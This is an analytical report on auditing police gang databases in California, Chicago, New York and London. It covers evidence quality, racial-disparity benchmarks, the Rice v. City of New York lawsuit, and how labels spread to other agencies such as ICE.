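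Arrests held up even worse as evidence. In nine of the 29 failures, the auditor could find no arrest at all. The other 20 arrests were for common offenses with no necessary link to gangs, such as drug possession or violating probation. CalGang's governing committee had never said which offenses counted, so the auditor used the list in California's gang statute. Sonoma's administrator objected that "possession of ammunition by a gang member is a gang crime". This reasoning is circular because the arrest was supposed to help show that the man was a gang member.

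Los Angeles police made the same mistake in an entry that cited a reliable source, although the supporting document mentioned none. The department's administrator explained that the source was the officer who had decided that the person was a gang member, which meant that the officer's opinion could be used as evidence for itself.

When the auditor raised recorded admissions that did not match the files, agency staff often agreed that the entries were wrong and sometimes deleted them. At other times they pointed to different observations in the files that could have justified the listing. Those observations may justify keeping the person listed, but the database still contains a false statement about what the person said. A detective who relied on it to prepare for an interview would wrongly believe that the person had already made an admission.

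The auditor found two main causes of these failures. Clerks or designated officers, rather than the officers who had seen the person, often entered the information, and nobody independent checked it. Three of the four agencies let a single officer or analyst decide whom to add. Los Angeles required a supervisor's review before adding anyone and generally carried it out, yet 23% of the grounds in its sample still failed, so a supervisor's signature evidently does not guarantee that anyone has compared the entry with the source.

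### Gangs without evidence

The auditor also checked whether the gangs themselves belonged in the database. CalGang policy required a gang to have at least three members, a common name, sign or symbol, and a pattern of criminal gang activity. The auditor examined nine gangs, and the police could show for only one that they had established all this before entering it.

That gang came from Los Angeles, where the police had kept a list of its members and their arrests. Sonoma and Santa Ana had generally relied on short statements, in forms or emails, that a group qualified as a gang. Sonoma's sergeant destroyed these statements after copying the information into CalGang, so he had no documents for any of the four Sonoma gangs in the sample.

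Follow-up work showed that the groups did meet the definition by the time of the audit, but the police could not show that they had known this when they entered the groups in the database. The timing matters because once a gang is entered, agencies throughout the region can start listing its members. If the gang's entry is unsupported, all of its members' files share that weakness, and an auditor who checks only the individual files will miss it.

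### What 13 in 100 can and cannot show

If the 100 people had been a simple random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share without adequate support would be about 8% to 21%. This means, roughly, that the finding would be consistent with any true rate in that range.

But the auditor describes the 100 people only as a selection, not a random sample, and the agencies weren't chosen at random either. Taking 25 people from each agency also gave a county sheriff's office the same weight as the Los Angeles police. Seven of the 13 failures came from Sonoma, and without it the rate would be 6 in 75, or 8%. The 13% rate therefore can't reliably be applied to CalGang's 150,000 entries to conclude that almost 20,000 people were on the list without evidence.

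Comparisons between the agencies are also unreliable. Even if each group of 25 people had been chosen at random, the confidence interval would run from about 1% to 20% for Santa Clara and from 14% to 48% for Sonoma. Sonoma's record looks worse, and its 40% failure rate for individual grounds also suggests this, but 25 people from each agency are too few to say how much worse it is.

Like any audit of files, the CalGang audit cannot show what share of listings are false. The auditor also did not test how many gang members CalGang had missed, because the data had already been judged too unreliable to justify further tests.

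Sonoma's sheriff objected that the auditors had never examined a criminal-intelligence system before and had found no actual privacy violation. He also complained that the draft his office received was so heavily redacted that staff could not tell which records were at fault. The complaint about redaction is reasonable, because an agency cannot correct an entry it cannot identify. The objection about inexperience is weaker, because an auditor needs no background in gang policing to see that a database records an admission where the interview notes record a denial.

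### Checking every record at once

A computer can test a whole database for entries that cannot be true. In CalGang, the California State Auditor found 42 people who, according to their recorded birth dates, were less than a year old when police entered them. For 28 of them, the recorded grounds included an admission of gang membership. The auditor also found more than 600 deletion dates beyond the permitted limit. The city field contained telephone numbers and over 100 versions of the name Los Angeles, including "Los Angeleses".

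A record that appears to list a baby most likely contains a mistyped date, and the person behind it may well be an adult gang member. But a wrong birth date can attach the label to the wrong man if the name is common. It can also prevent age-based rules from working, such as a minimum age for entry or a duty to tell parents.

Whole-file checks have no sampling error, but they catch only entries that look impossible. A birth year typed as 1987 instead of 1978 would pass. The 42 infants in CalGang are therefore a sign of careless data entry, but they don't show how many of its birth dates are wrong.

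Chicago's data contained similar errors on a larger scale. The city's inspector general analyzed Gang Arrest Cards, the records that officers created when they identified someone they had arrested as a gang member. More than 134,000 people had received such a label over about a decade, ProPublica reported, usually after arrests for misdemeanors or petty infractions. Techdirt's *Chicago PD's Gang Database Is A Horrific Mess* (2019) reproduces the main counts from the inspector general's review:

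| Problem in Chicago's Gang Arrest Cards | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More than one date of birth | 21,380 | 15.9% |
| No reason given on any card | 15,648 | 11.7% |
| No gang named | 15,174 | 11.3% |
| More than one race | 6,233 | — |
| More than one gender | 903 | — |

The shares cannot be added together, because the same person may appear in several rows. The most serious finding is that police had labeled 15,648 people as gang members without recording a reason on any card, so a reviewer would have had no stated reason to test.

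Chicago's 11.7% and California's 13% measure different things. California's auditor checked whether the files supported the grounds in the database. The Chicago figure counts only people whose cards gave no grounds. Some of the reasons on the remaining cards may also have had no evidence behind them, so the share of unsupported entries in Chicago could have been much higher.

The birth dates have several possible explanations. Someone arrested twice may have given a false date the second time, or a clerk may have mistyped the date. Police may have merged two people with the same name into one record. This is the most dangerous possibility because one man's gang label is then applied to the other. Officers could also label people they had stopped but not arrested, and ProPublica reported that these names could go into the system without anyone checking that they belonged to the right person.

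Some birth dates and ages were impossible. The inspector general found 90 records with a birth date before 1901, according to StateScoop's *Chicago police's gang database is disorganized and inaccurate, report finds*, and 80 people with a recorded age of zero, according to ProPublica. A year earlier, ProPublica had found similar problems in a set of 128,000 entries, including 15 people listed as over 100 years old.

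StateScoop reported that most of the people on Chicago's cards had stated their gang affiliation when officers arrested them. If those statements were genuine, many of the labels may have been right despite the poor data. But in California, almost a quarter of recorded admissions had no adequate support, so some of Chicago's may also be unreliable. Chicago's police superintendent, Eddie Johnson, agreed with most of the inspector general's findings and promised clearer standards, better training and regular audits.

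### New York's sample of 494

For its 2023 report, OIG-NYPD checked for missing fields and also read what officers had written. It first drew a random sample of entries from 2013 to 2022 and found that many forms gave too little reason for the listing. Police officials replied that officers had been writing fuller accounts since 2018. OIG-NYPD then drew a larger random sample from 2018 onward and analyzed 494 entries.

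This choice removed entries from the database's first five years from the main analysis. The department says its paperwork was thinner in those years, so leaving them out made the test fairer to current practice but easier to pass. The results may therefore understate the problems in the database as a whole.

The two-source rule offers the clearest measure because the form had a space for each source's name. Of the 494 people, 136 were in the database at least partly on the ground that two independent sources had identified them. Ten of their forms listed no source and 27 listed only one, so 37 of the 136 (27%) did not show the two sources required. Because the sample was random, the rate for all such entries in those years can reasonably be estimated at roughly 20% to 35%. Some of the 37 people may still have qualified on another ground.

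The other grounds varied widely:

- **Known associates.** Fewer than a third of the forms gave enough detail to support the claim, and only 30% named a particular gang member with whom the person associated.
- **Tattoos and scars.** Most forms did not describe the mark, or gave it as "unknown".
- **Gang locations.** Many forms were adequate, but some named no place and others gave an entire large precinct.
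- **Colors and hand signs.** Officers seldom used these grounds but generally documented them well.
- **Social media.** Some forms referred to a person's whole account without identifying a post.

In some narratives, the officer asked for a person to be entered as a member of a named gang but gave no reason. Four people were supposed to approve each entry at the time, but they had little to review in such cases. In about 10% of the sample, the same person had filled more than one of the four roles.

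The inspectors looked separately at 19 children who were 13 or 14 when police listed them. In seven cases, the same officer had nominated the child and approved the nomination as supervisor, which removed the second opinion where it mattered most. The inspectors chose these cases because the children were young, so the figure is weak evidence about other entries.

### New York's sample of 531

Two years later, the inspectors checked whether the department had improved. The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD Reviews NYPD's Response* (2025) covers 531 people, but they are not a single random sample of the database. For 383 of them, the inspectors checked whether police had reviewed old entries on time. The findings about new evidence come from the other 148, whom police had added after tightening the rules in October 2023.

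Those 148 included every adult police added over about six months and every child they added over almost nine months. For those periods, the results are close to a full count and need no margin of error. They may not hold for later entries, because the department knew that inspectors were watching.

Of the 148 entries, 97 were based on social-media posts alone, 31 on two sources, 13 on an admission to an officer, and 7 on both posts and sources. The paperwork had clearly improved, with officers giving more specific reasons and attaching screenshots or links to every entry based on social media, although three lacked the web address that the policy required. Only one of the 148 entries had skipped the required levels of approval.

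The inspectors could not properly check the posts, however, because the images on the forms were too small to see clearly. They relied on the officers' descriptions, which almost always accompanied the images. Their review therefore shows that officers attached and described posts, but not that the posts showed gang membership. A future audit should examine the original images and have a second reviewer judge them without seeing the officer's description.

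The 31 entries based on two sources had more obvious problems. In four of them, the officer who nominated the person also appeared as one of the two independent sources. In 19, the explanations lacked detail and looked copied and pasted. A typical explanation was that a detective or field intelligence officer knew the person to be a gang member, with no account of how the officer knew.

Three officers wrote those 19 forms. One quoted the same two detectives in the same words at least six times, and once left the wrong person's name in the text. The second used identical wording for six people despite consulting different detectives, and named himself or herself as a source in three cases. The third reused one passage seven times, changing the sources' titles and the gangs.

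A listing with copied wording can still be accurate, because two detectives may really know six members of the same gang and police forms encourage stock phrases. But such a form doesn't show a reviewer whether the detectives watched the person collect money for the gang or only saw his name in another police record. The New York City Department of Investigation recommended that sources explain their belief and that nominating officers stop counting themselves as sources, and the department's 2026 policy contains both requirements.

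The concentration among three officers also suggests an inexpensive check. Software can search the entire database for passages that recur under different names and flag them, along with every form that lists the nominating officer as a source or approver. An auditor can then read the flagged files and the same officers' other entries.

### When officers invent the evidence

A dishonest entry may pass all these tests, because the officer who makes up an admission can also write the report that supports it. To detect it, an auditor needs a record that the officer did not write, such as body-camera footage, a dispatch log or an interview with the person.

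In early 2019 a mother in Los Angeles received a letter from the police identifying her son as a gang member, and she complained. A supervisor compared the officers' paperwork with body-camera footage and found that they did not match. The inquiry spread to other officers in the Metropolitan Division, whose teams patrolled high-crime areas and recorded their stops on field interview cards.

In 2020, Los Angeles County prosecutors charged six officers with falsifying such records, accusing one of them of falsifying more than 40 cards. They said some cards recorded admissions of gang membership that people had not made on camera. That July, California's attorney general barred other agencies from using the CalGang records that the Los Angeles police had created.

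To convict an officer, prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he knew the card was false, but a department needs much less proof to correct a record. If the card lists an admission and the recording of the whole encounter contains none, the entry lacks support, whether the officer lied, misheard or copied the wrong name. The entry still lacks support if the officer is acquitted or the charge against him is dismissed.

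Auditors can also look for other cases by taking a random sample of entries that cite a spoken admission and watching the recordings. If the footage doesn't support an officer's cards, the auditor should then check all of that officer's other cards. If the mother had not received a letter, a review of the paperwork alone might have found nothing wrong.

Police and prosecutors in Phoenix invented a gang. In October 2020, officers arrested a group of people at a protest against police violence, and a grand jury indicted 15 of them on charges that included assisting a criminal street gang. The authorities called the gang ACAB, after the slogan "All cops are bastards". The protesters had chanted the slogan, and many wore black and carried umbrellas. The authorities presented all of this as signs of membership. A police witness compared the group to the Bloods and the Crips.

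This evidence resembled the grounds for many ordinary gang labels, such as a shared name, similar clothing and the company of other supposed members. It did not show that a criminal gang had existed before the march. An auditor who asked for the group's earlier crimes, as California's auditor did with the nine gangs in CalGang, would have found this gap without judging any individual protester.

Reporters at the television station ABC15 exposed the case in early 2021, and county prosecutors dropped the charges against the protesters that year. A law firm that the city had hired to investigate found no credible evidence that ACAB was a gang. The city suspended its police chief for one day.

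## Measuring racial disparity

Even when officers document every entry properly, a gang list can be biased if they apply the criteria mainly to people of one race. An assessor therefore has to count the people on the list by race and compare the result with a benchmark, such as the city's residents or its shooting suspects. The size of the measured disparity depends largely on the benchmark.

### Who is on the lists

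Black and Hispanic people make up more than 90% of the entries in the New York, Chicago and California databases. More than three-quarters of the people on London's list were Black.

| List | Date | Entries | Black | Hispanic or Latino | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, active entries | December 2022 | 16,141 | 69.5% | 29.3% | 98.8% |
| New York, active entries | February 2025 | 13,212 | — | — | 98.58% |
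| Chicago, Gang Arrest Cards | Review in April 2019 | More than 134,000 | — | — | 95% |
| CalGang, California | September 2025 | 9,948 | 20.9% | 71.3% | 92.2% |
| Gangs Violence Matrix, London | Report in 2018 | About 3,800 | 78% | — | — |

New York's 2022 shares are based on counts of 11,221 Black people and 4,729 Hispanic people, which Amsterdam News (2023) took from the OIG-NYPD report. The February 2025 share comes from the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) of Devone Rice, Tyzjay Davis and Quamari McAllister, three Black men who are suing the city over the database. That share is an allegation, but they also quote police testimony from the same month that 99% of the people in the database were people of color.

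According to the New York City Department of Investigation, New York's active list had shrunk to 8,563 people by October 2025, and its demographics were largely consistent with earlier years. The police had cut the list by almost half in under three years. An assessor should report both the reduction and the largely unchanged racial make-up, because thousands fewer people carry the label even if the disparity stays the same.

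The other figures have their own weaknesses. Some people in Chicago had more than one race on their cards. The California Department of Justice counts a person twice if two agencies in different regions each enter that person. The London figure comes from Amnesty International, which campaigned against the matrix.

### One list, several ratios

To measure the disparity, an assessor divides Black and Hispanic people's share of the list by their share of the benchmark, does the same for everyone else, and divides the first result by the second. In February 2025, Black and Hispanic people made up 98.58% of New York's active list. If they are half of the city's residents, the ratio is (98.58 ÷ 50) ÷ (1.42 ÷ 50), which means a Black or Hispanic New Yorker was about 69 times as likely as other New Yorkers to be on the list. The plaintiffs put the Black and Hispanic share of residents at 48.73%,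 which raises the ratio to 73.

The racial make-up of all residents is a poor benchmark for a list of people whom police link to violence, since most residents of every race are not involved in violence. The NYPD's *Crime and Enforcement Activity in New York City* breaks down victims, suspects and arrestees by race for 2024. The table below uses those figures and the housing authority figures that the plaintiffs cite for families in public housing.

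| Benchmark | Black or Hispanic share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| City residents | About 50% | 69 |
| Felony assault suspects, 2024 | 85.3% | 12 |
| Families in public housing, January 2025 | 87.9% | 9.5 |
| Murder suspects, 2024 | 89.1% | 8.5 |
| Robbery suspects, 2024 | 93.4% | 4.9 |
| Shooting victims, 2024 | 96.0% | 2.9 |
| Shooting arrestees, 2024 | 96.7% | 2.4 |
| Shooting suspects, 2024 | 97.3% | 1.9 |

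With shooting suspects as the benchmark, the ratio falls from 69 to 1.9. The number of people on the list per shooting suspect was 1.9 times as high for Black and Hispanic people as for people of other races. Unlike the original ratio, this one doesn't compare people's chances of being on the list. If shootings are the right measure of exposure to violence, they account for a factor of about 36 in the original 69 (69 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 36). The remaining factor of 1.9 could reflect bias, chance or differences in gang membership that shootings don't capture.

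The ratio also depends on which crime is used as the benchmark. Felony assault is also violent, but it gives a ratio of 12, six times the figure for shootings. Police can reasonably prefer shootings, because they say they use the database to prevent retaliation between armed crews. However, the department's current rules also allow it to keep someone on the list after an arrest for any violent crime, so a benchmark of shootings alone covers fewer crimes than the rules do.

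The low ratios also depend on a small number of people. Only about 188 of the 13,212 active entries in February 2025 were for people who were neither Black nor Hispanic. With another 173 such entries, their share of the list would have matched their share of shooting suspects, but the ratio measured against residents would still have been 36.

Counting Black and Hispanic people as one group hides a difference between them. According to the plaintiffs, non-Hispanic Black men and boys made up 69.35% of the active list in 2025 and 9.16% of residents, while Hispanic men and boys made up 27.45% of the list and 13.47% of residents. Black men and boys were therefore on the list at 3.7 times the rate of Hispanic men and boys. That ratio falls to about 1.3 when the benchmark is shooting suspects instead of residents. In a city of 8.5 million people, these shares mean that roughly one in 85 Black men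 and boys of all ages were on the active list, compared with one in 640 New Yorkers overall.

Using violence as the benchmark does not always bring the ratio close to one. In Amnesty's comparison, Black people made up 78% of those on London's matrix, 13% of Londoners and 27% of those whom police had identified as responsible for serious youth violence. The ratio is about 24 when the benchmark is population and almost 10 when it is serious youth violence. The Metropolitan Police could answer that much youth violence has no link to gangs, but it would then need figures for gang violence that did not depend on its own gang labels.

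### The argument that lists follow violence

In *Gang Databases Are Crucial to Shooting Reduction Efforts*, the criminologist Anthony Braga (2026) defends New York's database by comparing the racial makeup of the list with that of the city's shooting victims and suspects. He writes that disproportionality alone "does not establish bias", and cites an estimate that gang members are involved in at least 65% of the city's shootings, as victims, attackers or both. If that is right, even unbiased officers who set out to list the people most likely to shoot or be shot would produce a list whose racial makeup differed greatly from the city's. James Essig, a police official, made the point sarcastically at a 2019 council hearing, saying that the department "does not control the recruitments for criminal groups".

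This is a good reason not to treat the ratio of 69 as proof of bias, but it does not show that police have chosen the right people. New York recorded 688 shootings in 2025, and the database held 8,563 people that October. Even if a different person on the list had carried out each shooting, about 92% of those listed would not have shot anyone that year. A list could match the racial make-up of shooters and still consist largely of their neighbors and classmates, who tend to be of the same race.

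Braga also argues that abolishing the database could increase the disparity. Officers who don't know which young men belong to gangs may stop far more young men, as he says Boston police did after a notorious murder in 1989. He points to research on laws that bar employers from asking about criminal records. White applicants received 7% more callbacks than Black applicants before the laws took effect and 43% more afterwards, apparently because employers who could not see whether applicants had a record guessed from their race.

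The comparison with hiring is suggestive, but a gang label is less reliable than a criminal record. Without the database, officers would still have arrest records and case files. Braga acknowledges that he knows of no research on whether abolishing a gang database would reduce or increase policing of young people of color. He also accepts that vague criteria and possible police bias are real problems, and cites a study that cast doubt on whether legal factors could explain the disparities in CalGang.

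### Suspects, excluded groups and discretion

Critics reply that figures on suspects reflect policing as well as crime. This objection is strongest for arrests, because officers make more arrests where they patrol more. When a suspect has not been arrested, police usually get the suspect's race from the victim's description, which depends less on patrols. But descriptions are often missing. In 2024, the NYPD knew the race of 73% of robbery suspects and 83% of felony assault suspects.

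Police have less influence over the number of shooting victims than over the other benchmarks, because the department counts a shooting only if a bullet hits someone. The ratio of 2.9 is therefore hard to dismiss as a product of biased policing. But victims are an imperfect stand-in for gang members, since some are bystanders and others are shot in family quarrels or drug deals.

The definition of a gang also affects a list's racial make-up. The plaintiffs say that Shea, then chief of detectives, testified in 2018 that the database left out mostly white criminal organizations, such as Russian and Albanian ones. Another official said in 2019 that police tracked traditional organized crime differently because it crossed borders and required work with federal agencies. That is a plausible reason for separate records, but police may not apply it consistently. In 2024 a police commander told an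 interviewer that the database was crucial to policing Venezuelan, Ecuadorian and Colombian gangs.

The plaintiffs also allege that the database has never included the Proud Boys, a far-right group with its own colors and tattoos, although members have been convicted of attempted gang assault in New York. They say the same of two white supremacist groups, Patriot Front and Maniac Murder Cult. Their exclusion would not prove bias by itself, because police may track extremists in another system. To make a fair comparison, a reviewer would have to examine any such system too, and check whether it exposes white suspects to the same searches and stops as the gang label.

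Even within the groups that police track, officers choose whom to enter. According to the plaintiffs, officials told the council in 2018 that the department did not enter everyone who met the criteria. When the committee's chairman asked what would happen if he met two criteria, Shea replied that the chairman probably wouldn't be entered, because the rules said only that police "can" enter someone. This discretion can keep harmless people off a list, but it also means that the criteria alone cannot explain the list's racial make-up, since officers may spare some groups more often than others.

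The plaintiffs point to training slides as evidence of how officers make that choice. The slides allegedly presented attendance at the Puerto Rican Day Parade and "Mexican" tattoos as signs of gang membership. One included the question of whether Serena Williams was a gang member because of a dance she performed after winning Olympic gold. Another showed the rapper Drake as an example of someone in an expensive coat that might indicate gang ties, next to a white television presenter in an ordinary coat. The plaintiffs say every example of gang clothing showed a Black or Latino person. If their description is accurate, the slides are more direct evidence of bias than any ratio, but a court would still need to know who saw them and whether they affected database entries.

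### How extra stops can produce more entries

When police watch people on a list, they can gather evidence for adding those people's friends. Suppose two hypothetical neighborhoods, North and South, each have 1,000 young men, of whom 50 belong to a gang. The men in both places behave identically, but police have listed 40 members in North and 20 in South because of past patrols.

Officers stop each man on the list five times a year, and stop each of the others once every ten years on average. In one out of ten stops of a listed man, they also add a companion to the list as an associate of a known member.

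| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| On the list at the start of year 1 | 40 | 20 |
| Recorded stops in year 1 | 296 | 198 |
| New entries in year 1 | 20 | 10 |
| On the list at the start of year 2 | 60 | 30 |
| Recorded stops in year 2 | 394 | 247 |
| New entries in year 2 | 30 | 15 |
| On the list at the start of year 3 | 90 | 45 |

After two years, the gap between the neighborhoods has grown from 20 entries to 45, although nobody's behavior has changed. North has only 50 gang members, so at least 40 of the 90 people on its list are there wrongly, while South's list could still be entirely correct. North also has far more recorded stops, which a commander might mistake for proof that it needs more patrols.

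The ratio between the two lists stays at two to one, so in this example the extra stops preserve the original disparity instead of creating it. The stops would make the ratio worse if officers also watched North more closely because of its longer list. They would do less harm if police could not list people for the company they keep.

New York removed association as a separate ground for listing someone in 2023, which should weaken this effect. The NYPD also states that an entry alone does not justify a stop. But an officer who stops a listed man may still learn a friend's name, look for the friend's social-media posts or later act as one of the two sources. To check for this, an auditor can trace each new entry to the encounter that first drew police attention to the person and count how many began with a stop of someone already on the list.

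### Rice v. City of New York

A federal class action challenges the disparity in New York as unlawful. Rice, Davis and McAllister filed it under pseudonyms on April 30, 2025. They say none of them has ever belonged to a criminal group. They want to represent all Black and Latino people whom the police have entered in the database or will enter in future, and they are asking the court to shut down the database.

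The plaintiffs make nine claims. Eight come in pairs, one under the US Constitution and one under New York's. In these pairs, they allege that police deliberately target Black and Latino people, that the entry rules are too vague, that the database discourages free speech and association, and that officers detain listed people longer than necessary to question them about unrelated matters. The ninth claim is under the city's law against biased policing. The three men also seek damages for themselves.

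Rice says officers arrested him for jaywalking in September 2023 and held him for about five hours, during which gang detectives questioned him about other matters. The charge was dismissed. Davis says a relative saw his photograph on a bulletin board of gang members outside a police station, and that police kept stopping him after they moved him to the inactive list. McAllister, an emergency medical technician with the fire department, says officers found that he was in the database, then searched his pockets but not those of the driver he was with. They arrested him over a pocketknife, and that charge was also dismissed.

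On December 29, 2025, Judge Cogan refused to dismiss the case against the city. At that stage he had to treat the plaintiffs' factual claims as true, so he did not decide whether police discriminated against anyone. He dismissed the police commissioner and two other officials as defendants because suing them in their official roles duplicated the claim against the city.

The city had argued that the men could not seek an order against future stops because further mistreatment was speculative. Cogan disagreed, citing the repeated stops that Rice and Davis described, although he doubted that McAllister's two stops were enough. He also rejected the argument that the police had no policy of discriminating, because a rule that doesn't mention race can still violate the Constitution if officials deliberately use it to discriminate. He found it irrelevant that some people in the database might be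 gang members, since gang members have rights too.

Cogan refused to certify the class for now. He called the plaintiffs' arguments compelling but wanted more evidence, including police records on the three men and original data on the database's composition. The plaintiffs can apply again after a limited exchange of evidence. He also denied their request for anonymity, partly because the city needed to know who they were to check their accounts.

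The men filed their amended complaint under their own names on January 20, 2026, and the city answered on February 3. The court dealt with evidence disputes in the spring, issued a protective order in May, and issued a scheduling order on July 7, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Plantiffs 1-3 v. The City of New York*. The case was still in progress in July.

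How much the benchmark matters depends on the legal claim. To win an equal protection claim under the US Constitution, the plaintiffs must prove intentional discrimination, so even a ratio of 69 would not be enough without evidence such as the training slides or the treatment of white groups. The city's biased-policing law also lets people challenge a practice because of its unequal effect. The city can then try to justify the practice by showing that it serves an important policing purpose.

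### Telling bias from exposure to violence

Bias in who gets listed and unequal exposure to violence can both contribute to the same racial disparity, so a useful test has to distinguish between them. One such test is a blind review, in which reviewers would read the evidence from a sample of files after someone else had removed names, photographs, addresses and other signs of race. Gang names would also have to be removed, since the plaintiffs say the database includes groups called "Haitian Mafia" and "The Mexican Boys".

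If reviewers found 30% of Black people's entries unsupported but 10% of white people's, that would suggest police had accepted weaker evidence against Black people. Similar rates would make that explanation less likely. New York's database has so few entries for people who are neither Black nor Hispanic that reviewers could read all of them and compare them with a random sample of the rest.

A blind review of the list cannot detect bias in whom police left off, so an assessor also needs to examine people police could have entered but didn't. One source is a random sample of closed investigations into group violence, including cases that involve white supremacists and traditional organized crime. Reviewers would apply the entry criteria to everyone in the case files and check who was on the list. If police had entered 60% of eligible Black and Hispanic people but only 20% of eligible white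 people, differences in exposure to violence could not easily explain the gap. The assessor should also compare nominations that supervisors rejected, if the department keeps them.

Another check is to compare how often listed people are later injured. If hospital records showed that white people on the list were much more likely than Black people on it to be shot in the following two years, that would suggest police had waited for stronger signs of danger before listing white people. Hospital records are better for this than arrests, because being listed can itself make a person more likely to be arrested. But with fewer than 200 people in the comparison group, a handful of shootings could change the result, so an assessor would need to combine data from several years or cities.

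An assessor can compare young men of different races who live on the same streets and had similar records of violence before any entry in the database. If they are equally likely to be on the list, differences between neighborhoods probably explain much of the citywide disparity. The assessor would then need to check whether police look for gangs equally hard in other neighborhoods with similar levels of violence.

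Outsiders cannot do most of this with the figures New York publishes. The New York City Department of Investigation recommended in 2025 that police publish the number of entries, renewals and removals each year, and the NYPD accepted the recommendation in January 2026. The recommendation does not include a breakdown by race. If police published those numbers by race, neighborhood and ground for entry, outsiders could at least see where a blind review should start.

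## Tracing who sees the label and what follows

A gang label affects someone only when another person sees it and acts on it. Once an assessor knows how police choose and document the names, they trace a label from the officer who entered it to everyone who can read it. One way to start is to pick a real entry and list every screen, printout and outside system where it appears. For each one, the assessor notes who has access to it, whether it shows the evidence or only the label, and whether it is the original record or a copy.

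The assessor should also work backward, collecting arrest reports, bail papers and immigration files that describe someone as a gang member and finding out where each claim came from. This can uncover routes that nobody authorized or remembers, which the assessor could miss by only tracing forward from the database along the routes police know about.

### Access in New York and Chicago

In 2023, OIG-NYPD found that one detective and a supervisor controlled which names went into New York's database. About 10,000 officers could open the forms that gave the grounds for each entry. All 33,763 uniformed officers could search for a person by name in the Domain Awareness System, the department's main search tool, and see which group the person supposedly belonged to.

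Nearly 24,000 officers could therefore see the label but not the evidence for it. An officer who stopped a car and searched the driver's name might see him listed as a member of a violent crew without seeing that a colleague had added him because of an emoji.

The department's policy barred it from sharing database information with the city's housing authority, ICE or private employers running background checks. It could share the information with prosecutors, other police forces and city agencies for purposes such as criminal investigations, lawsuits and disciplinary cases. Police told the inspectors that, as far as they knew, no outside agency had ever asked for or received any.

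Those limits applied only to the database. Precincts kept their own gang information, and the department could share it under looser rules. Prosecutors said they could get gang affiliations from police search results or by asking local officers. An assessor who checked only the database's disclosure records would miss both routes.

Chicago had far weaker controls. Its police shared gang information with more than 500 outside agencies, including immigration authorities, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds a Lack of Controls and Procedural Fairness Protections*. No agreements governed how those agencies could use the information, and nobody checked how they used it, so the city could not say how many arrests, detentions or refusals its labels had led to. The police promised a new system but gave no date and planned to keep all the existing data.

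### The Newham leak

London's Metropolitan Police shared the Gangs Violence Matrix with local councils, which worked with police to reduce gang violence. In January 2017, an employee of Newham council, in east London, emailed a redacted version and, by mistake, the unredacted list to 44 people inside and outside the council. The unredacted list covered 203 people. It contained their dates of birth, home addresses and alleged gangs, and included notes on whether police considered them knife carriers or prolific firearms offenders.

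Between May and September that year, rival gang members obtained photographs of the list through Snapchat. Newham had several serious gang attacks in 2017, and some of the victims were on the leaked list. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, said it could not establish that the leak had caused any of the attacks. It fined the council £145,000 in April 2019 and criticized it for failing to report the leak and for waiting until December 2017 to begin its own investigation.

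A rival who gets a man's address from the leak may attack him whether he is a current gang member, a former one or someone police listed by mistake. The leak also shows that police had little control over the list once it left their systems. Newham had a legitimate reason to receive it, but most of the 44 recipients probably did not need every person's home address.

### New York's finding of no demonstrated harm

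OIG-NYPD looked for evidence that being in New York's database had harmed any person or group, and found none. Advocates had told the inspectors they feared that being listed would lead to more surveillance, higher bail, eviction from public housing, harsher immigration enforcement, and discrimination by employers and schools.

Three people who said the database had harmed them were in fact listed in it. One had spent more than 18 months in jail after a mass arrest. Prosecutors later dropped many of the more serious charges, and the person pleaded guilty to a marijuana charge and was sentenced to time served. Another said prosecutors had pressed for gang intelligence during plea talks, in a case that was eventually dismissed. The third described bad encounters with police. The inspectors did not determine whether the database had played a part in any of these cases.

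They offered several possible reasons for finding no harm. Inclusion in the database may be harmless. Police also keep gang labels elsewhere, so a label that caused a bad outcome might not have come from the database. The department also did not tell people they were listed and had long refused requests for the information, so someone who lost a job offer because of the label would probably not have known to complain about it.

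The inspectors also did not compare what happened to listed and unlisted people. They said a proper test would have to follow people over time, record their work, housing and education, and separate the effect of the database from that of earlier convictions. This was beyond the scope of their report. Their finding therefore counts against confident claims that the database ruins lives, but it is only weak evidence that the database is harmless.

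Their question was also narrower than the one that matters to a listed person. If an officer searches someone because of a gang label, it makes little difference to that person whether the label was in the central database or a precinct file.

A better study would compare people whose nominations supervisors approved with people whose nominations they rejected. Suppose police stopped people in both groups about twice a year before the decision. If they then stopped those in the approved group six times a year and those in the rejected group still twice, the label would be a likely cause. But the approved group may have been more active in gangs, so the researcher should compare people with similar evidence against them.

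### Stops, courts, jobs and housing

The evidence for the other feared effects is uneven. On stops, the NYPD told the inspectors that gang affiliation can inform an officer about a person's "motive, dangerousness, or potential involvement in nearby incidents". An officer who believes a driver is dangerous is likely to treat him differently, which may protect the officer if the label is right. Several people, including the men suing New York, say police stopped or searched them because of the label. Nobody has published a comparison showing how many extra stops result.

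The evidence on bail and plea offers is mostly conflicting testimony. Defendants and advocates say gang claims make both worse for defendants, while prosecutors told OIG-NYPD that being in the database affects neither charges nor plea negotiations. Gang membership is not a crime in New York, and a database entry is not admissible as evidence. Several prosecutors' offices gathered their own gang intelligence, and some doubted that the police information was current. These are good reasons to think the database has limited influence in court. However, the prosecutors were describing their own conduct, and the inspectors did not report checking the prosecutors' answers against case files.

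Sentencing is a greater concern in states such as California, where a sentence can be years longer if prosecutors prove a gang link. CalGang policy barred experts from relying on an entry, but the California State Auditor identified at least four appeals cases that referred to CalGang as support for an expert's opinion about gang membership. These cases show that labels reached courtrooms, but not that a wrong label lengthened any defendant's sentence.

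The same auditor found that three law-enforcement agencies had used CalGang to screen people for jobs or military service, which is direct evidence that being listed can affect employment. In New York, someone sued in 2018 over alleged harm to their employment, but the city got the case dismissed in 2021. The evidence is weakest for effects on housing. OIG-NYPD reported fears of eviction but no confirmed case, and NYPD policy barred sharing the list with the housing authority.

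### How local labels reach immigration officers

The evidence is strongest for immigration enforcement, because government files and court records show officials acting on gang labels. The Intercept's *State Cops Quietly Tag Thousands as Gang Members* traced several routes by which gang entries reach ICE and reported that at least eight states and large municipalities share them.

| Route | Example | Reported detail |
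|---|---|---|
| National police file | Texas | The state uploads TxGANG entries to the Gang File of the FBI's National Crime Information Center, which ICE can search |
| Direct access | Chicago | Immigration authorities searched the city's gang data at least 32,000 times from 2009 to 2018 |
| State police system | Illinois | State police shared their gang database with the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, for 17 years before the practice drew attention |
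| Partner agency | Los Angeles County | State officials allow the sheriff's office to share CalGang with Homeland Security |
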